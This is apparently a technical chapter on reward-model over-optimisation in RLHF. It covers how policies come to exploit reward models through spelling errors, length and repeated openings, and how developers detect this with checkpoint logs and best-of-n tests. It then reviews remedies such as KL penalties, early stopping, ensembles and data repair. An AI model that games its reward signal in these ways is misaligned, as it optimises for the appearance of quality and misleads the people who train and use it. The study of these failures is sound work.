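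To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But a curve based on log M itself explained 99.0%, too close for the statistical test to distinguish. The square root of log M fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human ratings.

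### How much of the reward gain came from length

Response length is a better-studied example of a surface feature that grows under optimisation. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations that a language model generated when given good or bad instructions.

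Researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into groups by length, each spanning 20 tokens, and measured how much the score improved within each group. Any further improvement in the overall score came from longer answers.

| Comparisons | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Gain in score | Share of gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
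| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from length. Answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, which may explain why the policy raised its score there in other ways. The WebGPT figure is less reliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with three times the KL penalty. The shares of the gain at equal length were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. The stronger penalty reduced the total gain but did not consistently make length less important.

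They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI's language models, preferred the resulting answers to the original policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The simulated raters may favour length, but that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original policy gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training towards a target length must have changed the answers in other ways that the raters liked.

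The preference for longer answers became stronger at each stage. In all three datasets, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one. The trained reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, and optimisation then made the WebGPT policy's answers more than twice as long. A preference for spelling errors could grow in the same way from an equally small imbalance. Some of the growth in length may be a real improvement, because longer answers often contain more useful information, but typos are unlikely to make an answer better.

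Length mattered less in the Reddit project, where summaries had to stay under 48 tokens. Differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that the larger policy trained on human feedback had over its counterpart trained by imitation. When the results were adjusted for length, labellers still preferred the feedback-trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

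### A learned preference or a scoring error

Two of the possible explanations for the Reddit misspellings call for different remedies. The reward model may have learned from its training comparisons to score misspelled text higher, or its scores may be unreliable on text unlike those comparisons. The odd output may look the same in both cases.

Gao and colleagues connect these cases to different forms of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the simplest form, the score is the true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed and vary equally, each additional point of score brings half a point of quality. Quality never falls as the score rises, so this noise can't produce the decline in their curves. They attribute the decline mainly to policies producing text outside the range the reward model was trained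 on, although they didn't test that explanation separately.

A preference learned from hand-edited answers fits another form that they describe, in which two things occur together because they share a cause. A person who edits an answer can both improve it and introduce typing errors. Selecting for errors then produces more errors without the improvement. If only the first error earns a reward, the damage is limited, because quality stops falling once every answer contains one. A continuing decline would suggest that each further error also earns a reward, or that the scores have become unreliable for other reasons.

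| Evidence | Learned preference | Scoring error on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a typo to an ordinary completion | Raises the score | Has no effect or lowers the score |
| Errors during optimisation | Increase from the start | Appear after the policy has moved far |
| A second reward model trained on the same comparisons | Probably has the same preference | May favour a different oddity |
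| Remedy | Correct the comparisons | Optimise less, or collect comparisons of the new text |

These expectations follow from the two mechanisms, but they can mislead. A learned preference that appears only among the highest scores may also show up late, as in the toy example, and two reward models built from the same language model may share the same scoring errors. The most informative test is therefore to correct the misspellings in the optimised policy's answers, add misspellings to ordinary completions, and compare how the scores change. If correcting the optimised answers doesn't change their scores, the reward model may be rewarding a template that includes the errors rather than the errors themselves.

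Both causes can contribute to one habit. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contain only cases in which longer answers are better. It learns a preference that is correct for those answers, then applies it to lengths at which more words no longer help. They report that optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Balancing the data for length would weaken such a preference, but the reward model's scores for answers much longer than any in its training data would still be extrapolations.

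## Choosing how hard to optimise and when to stop

During training, a developer saves copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, and later picks one to release. The reward model's score isn't enough to choose by, because it can keep rising after quality has stopped improving, and it doesn't show whether the latest gain came from better answers or from more spelling errors. The developer therefore needs other measurements, taken often enough to detect a habit while it is still rare.

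### What to record at each checkpoint

Each checkpoint should answer the same 500 or so prompts, none of them used in training. The developer then records:

- the average score, relative to the reference model's on the same prompts
- the KL divergence from the reference model
- spelling errors per thousand words, with a list of the most common wrong words
- the average length
- repeated phrases, including the share of answers that begin with the same line
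- blind human ratings of about 200 answers, each paired with the reference model's answer to the same prompt.

The developer can use the log-probabilities of the sampled answers to estimate the KL divergence. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A normal value is weak evidence about spelling, since errors can spread while adding little to the divergence.

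Repeated phrases need their own entry because a policy can earn high ratings while its answers become more alike. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that, in experiments on story writing, 94% of the answers from one highly rated checkpoint began with the same line.

The training comparisons provide a baseline for surface features. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) plots features such as length at successive training steps, next to their values in the preferred and rejected answers. If a policy misspells more often than the preferred answers did, its error rate has gone beyond what the labels rewarded.

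A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is a poor substitute for the human ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with a general-purpose language model that hadn't seen the data. With the general-purpose model, they found more cases where quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

### Reading four checkpoints

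The following log is invented. Step 0 is the reference model.

| Step | Score | KL | Errors per 1,000 words | Words per answer | Most common opening line | Raters prefer it to step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 110 | 2% | – |
| 200 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.2 | 112 | 3% | 62% |
| 400 | 1.4 | 9 | 0.9 | 115 | 3% | 63% |
| 800 | 1.8 | 16 | 4.0 | 116 | 4% | 61% |

The first 200 steps improved the ratings. After that, the score gain doubled but the ratings didn't change. By the Bradley–Terry formula, score gains of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.8 predict that raters will prefer the new answers about 71%, 80% and 86% of the time. The gap between the predicted and actual rates therefore grows from 9 percentage points to 25.

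Between steps 200 and 800, spelling errors became twenty times as common, reaching an average of 0.46 per answer. Length and opening lines barely changed, so they can't explain the extra score. If each error adds 0.99 points, as in the earlier worked example, errors account for about 0.44 of the 0.9 points gained over those steps. The developer still has to find out where the rest came from.

The error count also gives an earlier warning than the ratings. Five hundred answers contain about 11 errors at step 200 and 52 at step 400, a difference far too large to be chance. With 200 rated pairs, each preference rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a change in quality of several points between checkpoints could go unnoticed.

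Ratings can also stay flat because the content is still improving while the spelling errors put raters off. To check, the developer can correct the spelling in the step 800 answers and have other raters compare the corrected copies with the step 0 answers. If the corrected copies win 70% of the time, further training is still improving the content, and the reward model is worth repairing. If they win 61%, the last 600 steps made no improvement that raters value.

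On this log, the developer should keep the checkpoint from step 200 and pause the run until the source of the errors is clear.

### Finding where the errors come from

A policy can misspell because it learned to imitate people who misspell or because the reward model favours misspelled text. Comparing the reference model, best-of-n and the trained policy helps separate these causes.

1. Draw 64 answers to each of 500 prompts from the reference model, using the same sampling settings as for the policy, and score them all.
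2. For each prompt, take one answer at random, then the highest-scoring answer among 4, among 16 and among all 64. Count the errors in each group.
3. Count the errors in one answer per prompt from the trained policy.
4. Take the best-of-64 answers that contain errors, correct only the spelling, and score them again.

The random answers come from a model that has not been trained against the reward model, so errors in them suggest that the model learned them by imitation, usually from human-written examples in supervised fine-tuning. A high sampling temperature can also cause misspellings because it makes unlikely tokens more common, so the developer should repeat the count at a lower temperature. If the errors remain, the next step is to check the fine-tuning examples.

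Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, so if errors become more common as n grows, the reward model must be selecting answers that contain them. In the earlier example, where best-of-64 raised the share of answers with an error from 1% to about 7%, the share would be about 2.2% for n = 4 and 4.1% for n = 16. Over 500 prompts, the number of answers with an error would rise from 5 with random selection to 35 with n = 64. The reward model may be selecting those answers for a casual tone or some other feature that accompanies errors, so the last step corrects only the spelling. If the scores then drop, the reward model is rewarding the errors themselves.

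| Errors in the reference model | As n grows | Errors in the trained policy | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | No change | About as common | Imitation |
| Common | Fall | Less common | Imitation, which the reward model is correcting |
| Rare | Rise | Common | Reward model |
| Common | Rise | More common | Both |
| Rare | No change or fall | Common | Something that appears only during policy training |

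The pattern in the last row could occur because the policy has moved to text that the reward model scores unreliably, or because it has found a misspelling so rare that 64 draws from the reference model never include it. Best-of-n can't detect either problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and that quality visibly declined in many of the reinforcement learning runs. The developer should therefore also run the earlier correction test on the policy's own answers.

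Imitation can also continue during policy training. Lambert describes recipes that add an imitation term to the main objective. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, used one based on ordinary pretraining text, and some versions of DPO use one that raises the probability of the preferred answers. If the preferred answers are hand-written improvements, the policy learns the editors' typing errors directly from this second kind of term, regardless of how the reward model scores them.

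### What a larger KL penalty does

Raising β is the simplest control, since it changes one number and needs no new data. It slows the spread of errors but can't make the policy avoid them, because when w is positive, the factor exp(w / β) from the previous section stays above 1 however large β is.

The penalty also depends on how rare something is, regardless of whether it is good or bad. Suppose that an error occurs in 1% of the reference model's answers and adds 0.99 points. A better way of organising the answer adds 1.5 points, but the reference model finds it only once in about 22,000 answers. The optimal policy would use them this often:

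| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 99.5% | 59% |
| Better organisation | 99.3% | 8% |

Doubling the penalty removes most of the improvement and leaves errors in more than half of the answers. Misspelling incurs little penalty because the reference model already does it occasionally, while a real improvement may require text that the reference model almost never writes. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, and that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point when this brings a real gain.

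Limiting optimisation can greatly reduce quality. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with a form of DPO that repeatedly samples new answers, using five values of β from 0.1 down to 0.002. They measured quality in Elo points, where a lead of 100 means winning about 64% of comparisons. The best checkpoint scored under 400 at β = 0.1, where optimisation was most limited, and over 1,100 at β = 0.002. These ratings came from a learned judge, so they may overstate the benefit that people would see.

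A developer can also choose a target divergence and adjust β to reach it. According to Lambert, the first project to apply RLHF to language models raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. Each update changed β by at most 2%, so doubling it took at least 35 updates. Using a target makes runs easier to compare because they end at similar divergences, but a target of 10 still easily allows a misspelling in every answer.

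Current practice favours a small fixed penalty coefficient β or no penalty. The training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent language models, omit the penalty. But Lambert attributes the penalty's declining role to rewards that a program can check, which are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model's score. These recipes are therefore not evidence that a developer can safely drop the penalty when training against a reward model.

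### Stopping early

Early stopping takes little extra work if the developer already saves and rates checkpoints, and it helps most when quality declines late in training. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy's rating peaked at 803 Elo points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy trained against a reward model not fine-tuned for the task.

The right stopping point varies from policy to policy. When the same group trained policies of four sizes against one type of reward model, the two smallest peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The two findings may be compatible, since a larger policy could reach a given divergence in fewer steps.

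Training to convergence with a larger penalty could give a better policy than stopping early at the same distance from the reference model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy in the middle of training may not yet have the highest reward possible at its current divergence. However, training to convergence requires a separate run for each value of β.

If the reward model has learned to prefer spelling errors, no stopping point avoids them entirely, because they become more frequent from the start of optimisation, along with the improvements. When many checkpoints are compared using noisy ratings, the highest-rated one tends to owe part of its score to luck, so the developer should collect new ratings for it before relying on the result.

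### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. In 2023, Coste and colleagues argued that ensembles defend effectively against over-optimisation, based on experiments with synthetic labels. Eisenstein and colleagues then tested ensembles on human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion.

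In one experiment, researchers pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Reddit summaries selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The last ensemble also took the most compute, because it required pretraining five models.

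Taking the lowest or median score across reward models can mislead because each model's zero point is arbitrary. The lowest score, for example, may just come from the model with the lowest zero. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulled the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Even ensembles from different pretraining runs failed when all their members favoured the same thing. After reinforcement learning on a set of assistant conversations, roughly 50% of answers contained lists, up from about 8% in the comparison data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post.

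A fault in the comparisons has the same effect, because every member learns it. Suppose that five reward models give spelling errors weights that average 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and agree on everything else. Averaging their scores shrinks the random differences between them but leaves the weight at 0.99. Taking the lowest score reduces the weight to about 0.64, but at β = 0.1 this would still raise the share of answers containing an error from 1% before training to about 86%.

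The lists probably had a different cause, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had begun producing text very unlike the training comparisons, and that all the reward models extrapolated to it in the same wrong direction. Agreement among the reward models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that share one network among several output layers, train small add-on modules for each member, or average the members' weights into a single model. These methods also leave the members with more in common. Against a preference for spelling errors, the most useful diversity would be in the members' training data. In the earlier example, a reward model trained only on comparisons between two model samples had a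 weight of −0.85, and taking the lower of its score and the faulty model's would penalise errors.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The developer can instead pause training, have raters compare the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. This costs more than the other controls, but the new comparisons cover the text the policy now writes.

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy is especially useful against spelling errors because a policy that misspells produces the pairs needed to correct the reward model. At step 800 in the invented log, about 37% of answers contain an error if errors occur independently. In 1,000 new pairs, about 466 would have errors in only one answer, compared with 158 in the 8,000 original comparisons between model samples. If raters choose the clean answer in 70% of these pairs, adding the new pairs to the earlier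 dataset reduces the fitted weight on an error from +0.99 to about +0.07. With 2,000 new pairs, the weight falls to about −0.22.

The timing matters because once nearly every answer contains an error, few pairs of the policy's answers differ in whether they have one, so the developer would have to compare the policy's answers with the reference model's. Raters also have to choose the winners themselves, because automatically labelling newly edited answers would add more of the faulty data.

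*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this approach over four rounds, using comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters, so the labels contained no human mistakes. Over-optimisation decreased with each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round.

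Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, although it takes more compute each time. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This suggests that a developer who has repaired the reward model should not resume training from a checkpoint that already misspells.

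### Updating the reward model without new ratings

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, which updates the reward model throughout training without new human labels. They give the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. They present the case as a diagram, without measurements, and don't report whether R2M would have prevented the collapse.

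R2M gives the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes an answer. An added attention layer combines information from them with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as preferred and rejected, then trains the added layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs. A second loss term trains the reward model to separate answers that it would otherwise score almost equally. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little compute.

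Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of chat answers. Adding R2M to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, raised it to 31.0%. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama runs.

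These gains are substantial, but the training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking. If the model overvalues apologies or spelling errors, the answer it ranks higher will often be the one with more of them, and training on that pair could strengthen the mistake. Fresh human comparisons avoid this problem because a rater can reject the answer that the reward model scored highest.

The hidden states might still help with monitoring. Huang and colleagues sorted answers by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, then measured how similar their hidden states were. The average similarity was 0.75 among normal answers, 0.67 among exploitative ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. With enough identified examples, a developer could use such a difference to flag suspicious answers for review.

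### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models that reason before judging do better in validation, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train policies against them.

Raychev and colleagues used *generative reward models*, language models that read two answers and write which is better. "Thinking" versions wrote out their reasoning first, while "answer-only" versions gave just the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on votes for Reddit stories, labelled the training data for both kinds and later rated the policies.

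The thinking models agreed with this judge more often at all five sizes tested. But in seven of eight matched training runs, the answer-only model produced the better policy. The average difference between the best checkpoints was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with thinking models also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 Elo points, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only models.

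A similar reversal appeared between two versions of one thinking model. Its agreement with the judge rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

The experiments don't show that reasoning caused the reversal, because the two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. The judge was an answer-only model, so it may have favoured policies trained with answer-only reward models. When Raychev and colleagues used a different language model to compare 80 pairs of answers, it preferred the answer-only policy's answer in 42 of them, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage.

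The result is still a reason not to choose a reward model by validation accuracy alone. A developer with several candidates can briefly train a small policy against each, keep the same log for every run, and have raters compare the policies' answers without knowing which reward model was used.

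## Correcting the data and the reward model

A developer who finds that a reward model prefers spelling errors can correct the comparisons it was trained on, change how it learns from them, or both. Correcting the comparisons is usually cheaper, because a script can fix spelling or generate new pairs in an afternoon, whereas human ratings cost money and one of the retraining methods took about 2,000 hours of GPU time. After any repair, the developer also has to retrain the reward model and then the policy, which otherwise keeps the habits it learned from the old scores.

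### Correcting the spelling

The simplest fix is to run a spellchecker over every answer, both preferred and rejected. In the worked example with 10,000 comparisons, automatic labels for hand-edited answers gave an error a weight of +0.99. Perfect correction would remove the spelling difference from all 472 pairs in which only one answer has an error, so nothing in the comparisons would favour misspelling. But it would also remove the evidence that raters dislike errors. The reward model's treatment of misspelled text would then depend on the language model it was built from.

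Imperfect correction helps surprisingly little. Suppose the spellchecker fixes 90% of the errors on both sides. Only about 48 informative pairs remain, but the misspelled answer is still preferred in 73% of them, so the best-fitting weight is +0.97. A short training run may learn less from 48 pairs than from 472, but a developer shouldn't count on that. Proofreading the edits works better because it removes the imbalance. If the share of edits with errors falls from 15% to 1.5% and the model's text is unchanged, the weight becomes −0.53.

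A tool that runs only on the edits can leave traces, such as uniform apostrophes or American spellings, that would distinguish the winning answers. Running the same tool on everything and then having a person proofread the edits is safer. Both steps should happen before raters see the text, because if a rater rejects an answer for a typo and the developer then corrects it, the label reflects a fault that is no longer there.

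Some text should keep its spelling:

- Quotations, including old letters and sentences that the user has asked about.
- Dialect. Reward models already tend to score African American Language lower, and "correcting" it would leave them with fewer good examples.
- Code, where a misspelled name can be the right one. The web's standard header for the previous page is "Referer", and a program that looks for "Referrer" won't find it.
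- Personal names, invented words and answers about spelling itself.

A script can skip code blocks, text in quotation marks and words copied from the prompt. Dialect is harder to detect automatically, so someone who knows the dialect should review a sample of the changes.

### Adding pairs in which the clean version wins

The developer can also take clean answers, misspell a copy of each with the script used for testing, and label the clean version as better. In the worked example, the misspelled answer is labelled better in 345 of the informative pairs and worse in 128, so adding about 217 pairs would make the counts equal. The last column of the table below shows how often an optimal policy would misspell at β = 0.1 if 1% of the reference model's answers contain an error.

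| Added pairs | Fitted weight on an error | Answers with an error after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.99 | 99.5% |
| 100 | +0.41 | 39% |
| 217 | 0.00 | 1% |
| 676 | −0.85 | under 0.001% |
| 2,000 | −1.82 | under 0.001% |

With 676 pairs, the weight matches the raters' dislike of errors. With 2,000 pairs, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the clean answer 86% of the time, but they choose it only 70% of the time. A single typo would then cancel 1.8 points of real quality, and the policy might learn to avoid any word that resembles a mistake.

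These numbers are for a reward model that can use only spelling. If the model already scores edits two points higher for other reasons, adding 217 pairs moves the weight from +0.02 to about −0.81. The right number of pairs therefore depends on the reward model, so the developer should add them in batches and repeat the spelling test after each retraining.

The added pairs could also teach the reward model to penalise rare words in general, because a misspelling is an unusual string of tokens. To prevent this, the developer can add pairs that contrast a common word with a rare but correct synonym, and label them as ties. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes a related proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model of preference learning, adding ties between equally good answers reduces reliance on irrelevant features without weakening what the model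 learns about relevant ones.

Labelling pairs as ties works for features that people don't care about, but it is a poor choice for spelling. In the worked example, labelling 1,000 clean-and-misspelled pairs as ties would leave the weight at +0.30, and no number of ties could make it negative.

### Blind ratings and balanced provenance

Having raters judge the edits blind requires one rating per edit. In the worked example, this alone lowers the weight on an error to +0.22, so bringing it to zero would then take about 51 clean-and-misspelled pairs instead of 217.

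These repairs leave in place the other signs that a person typed the winning answer. To weaken those signs too, the developer has to balance *provenance*, so that text typed by people loses about as often as it wins. The developer can pair people's rough drafts with better answers from a model, and pair two people's edits of the same answer.

Adding comparisons in which typed text loses to generated text takes far more work than fixing spelling alone. In the example, each one removes an average of 0.14 net wins for misspelling, so it would take about 1,550 to bring the weight to zero. The labels also have to be accurate, because marking good typed answers as losers would only teach the reward model a different mistake.

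A cheaper option is to have a language model retype every edit, so that both texts in each preference pair come from a model. But the model may put back the stock phrases that the editor removed. Developers can check whether one side still looks more human-typed by training a classifier to tell human-typed text from generated text and comparing its predictions for the preferred and rejected texts.

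### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Targeted repairs work only for clues that the developer knows about. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) look for a more general solution in *RRM*. They distinguish between how well each answer serves the prompt and *artifacts* that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening. A comparison may reflect both. They prove that ordinary comparisons can't always reveal whether artifacts influenced the choice, for example when the better answer always has the artifact.

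Their method creates new comparisons from existing ones:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four more borrowed from two other prompts.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each borrowed answer and label its own as the winner, even if a rater had rejected it in the original comparison.
3. Pair the borrowed answers with one another and label them as ties.
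4. Train the reward model on the original and new comparisons together.

Adding answers borrowed from other prompts gives each prompt up to eight more comparisons with a winner and six more ties. If the prompt is about mortgages, an excellent summary about fleas now loses to a mediocre answer about mortgages. Artifacts that are common among preferred answers also appear in the borrowed answers, which lose or tie.

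Liu and colleagues give the opening "Sure, here is the response:" as an example of an artifact. Suppose that 10% of preferred answers and no rejected ones start this way. In the original comparisons, when only one answer has the opening, that answer always wins, so a reward model whose only input was this opening would keep raising its weight. After all fourteen new comparisons per prompt are added, and a tie is counted as half a win, the answer with the opening wins only 53% of the time, which gives a weight of +0.14.

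In the same calculation, the weight on spelling errors in the worked example falls from +0.99 to +0.06. If the reward model already identifies from the topic which answer belongs to the prompt, the comparisons with a winner have little effect on how it scores spelling. The ties then mostly determine the weight, which is +0.13.

This method nearly removes the preference for errors but doesn't restore the raters' dislike of them, because it treats correct spelling like any other artifact, even though correct spelling is good whatever the prompt. The developer would still need some pairs of clean and misspelled answers. The method also assumes that a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, which is false if the answer is nonsense or harmful.

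With a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, the new comparisons raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. When Liu and colleagues used each reward model to train policies with DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. These gains are for general quality, so they don't show how well the method would remove a preference for misspelling.

### Changing the loss to discount a shortcut

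In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) change the training loss and leave the comparisons as they are. Their method, PRISM, needs a measure of each surface feature that the reward model might use as a shortcut. The measure can be a simple count, such as length, or a rating by a language model. For spelling, it could be the number of errors.

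The loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(score gap − λ₁ × K) + λ₂ × R.

K measures how similar the two answers are in the shortcut features. With spelling as the only feature and d as the difference in the number of errors, K = exp(−d² / ω²), where the developer chooses the width ω. For ω = 1, K is 1 when both answers have the same number of errors, 0.37 when they differ by one, and 0.02 when they differ by two. Because K is subtracted, the reward model needs a wider gap to achieve the same loss on pairs with the same number of errors. Training therefore concentrates more on pairs where spelling can't explain the choice.

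R is the squared correlation between score and shortcut across a batch of answers, summed over all shortcuts. It discourages the reward model from giving misspelled answers higher scores on average. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections.

Spelling errors are hard to target with R because they are rare. In the worked example, a batch of 128 answers would contain about three misspelled ones, too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Even a good reward model should show some positive correlation between score and typos in these data, because the edited answers are usually better and contain more typos. Forcing that correlation to zero could lower the scores of good edits.

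Ye and colleagues report that accuracy improved on unfamiliar kinds of comparisons and that policies trained afterwards relied less on shortcuts. Their main examples of shortcuts are length, tone and sycophancy, which can be measured in almost any answer.

### Rewriting answers along causal rubrics

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer specifies what should matter instead of listing what shouldn't. A language model identifies the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites weak answers to improve one of these qualities and strong answers to damage one. In each pair of original and rewrite, the better version is labelled as preferred.

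The method, called Crome, discourages reliance on everything else by placing pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labelling them as ties. It keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on these and the original comparisons.

In their abstract, Srivastava and colleagues report that average accuracy on RewardBench improved by up to 5.4%, but in their introduction they put the improvement at up to 4.5%. They report the 5.4% figure alongside gains of 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The reward model also did better in best-of-n selection and on *reWordBench*, whose alterations include typing errors.

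However, this method could strengthen a preference for errors if it is applied to hand-edited answers. Language models often fix typos without being asked. If a model does this while making an edited answer less accurate, the misspelled original wins against a correctly spelled copy. In the worked example, one such copy for each of the 2,000 edits would add 300 wins for misspelled text and raise the weight from +0.99 to +1.62. The ties would cancel part of this increase. Correcting the spelling before asking for rewrites would prevent the problem.

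### Reweighting the comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested a method called *patterning*. It estimates how each existing comparison affects chosen benchmark results, then gives that comparison more or less weight in a new training run, without adding any new comparisons.

RM-Bench pairs correct and incorrect answers in several styles. On Easy items, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted. On Normal items, both answers have the same style. On Hard items, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on length does well on Easy items and badly on Hard ones.

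The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model normally, then sample many slightly different versions of its weights.
2. For each comparison, measure whether its loss rises and falls together with the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard items across those versions. If a comparison's loss tends to move with the Hard loss, giving it more weight should improve Hard accuracy.
3. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy items and a lower one on Hard items, and calculate the smallest change in weights that should produce it.
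4. Train a new reward model with those weights.

When the calculation produces a negative weight, Wang and colleagues swap the preferred and rejected answers, which they did for 5.3% of the 74,508 comparisons. They also built a simpler correction that set weights from the difference in length alone. These are the accuracies from one run with a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
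|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only correction | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Patterning raised average Hard accuracy over five runs from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered average Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The reward model relied less on style, but accuracy on the Normal items fell slightly, so there is no sign that it became better at judging content.

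The length-only correction went too far, leaving the reward model more accurate on Hard items than on Easy ones. It also lowered the model's RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning. Wang and colleagues matched it to the scale of patterning's weights and didn't tune its strength, so a milder version might do better.

As a side effect, Patterning reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy versions of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 comparisons in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these comparisons, and the length of the winning answers explained about 60% of that reduction. Restoring their normal weight raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard items.

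A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, almost entirely avoided the side effect. But it gained less on Hard items and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. The resulting weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, but only weakly for a Llama model. Wang and colleagues did not train any policies, and they used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success.

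When a preference for misspelling is already known, adding a few hundred pairs takes much less work than patterning. Patterning would be more useful if the preference remained after that and nobody knew which comparisons caused it. The developer could then use the losses on pairs of clean and misspelled text as the target.

### How one correction can create another bias

Any of these repairs might remove the preference for spelling errors and still produce a policy with a new bad habit. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines this possibility for corrections aimed at one feature. The substitution can happen only if surface features occur together and partly indicate quality. When a correction makes one of them less rewarding, optimisation can favour another.

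Suppose a developer regresses a reward model's scores for a fixed set of answers on the answers' surface features and finds that a spelling error adds 0.99 points. Subtracting 0.99 from the score of every misspelled answer makes the measured weight of misspelling exactly zero on that set, because the developer calculated the correction from it. The policy will write different answers, for which 0.99 may be too much or too little, and the weights of other features may differ too.

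The paper classifies the result by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
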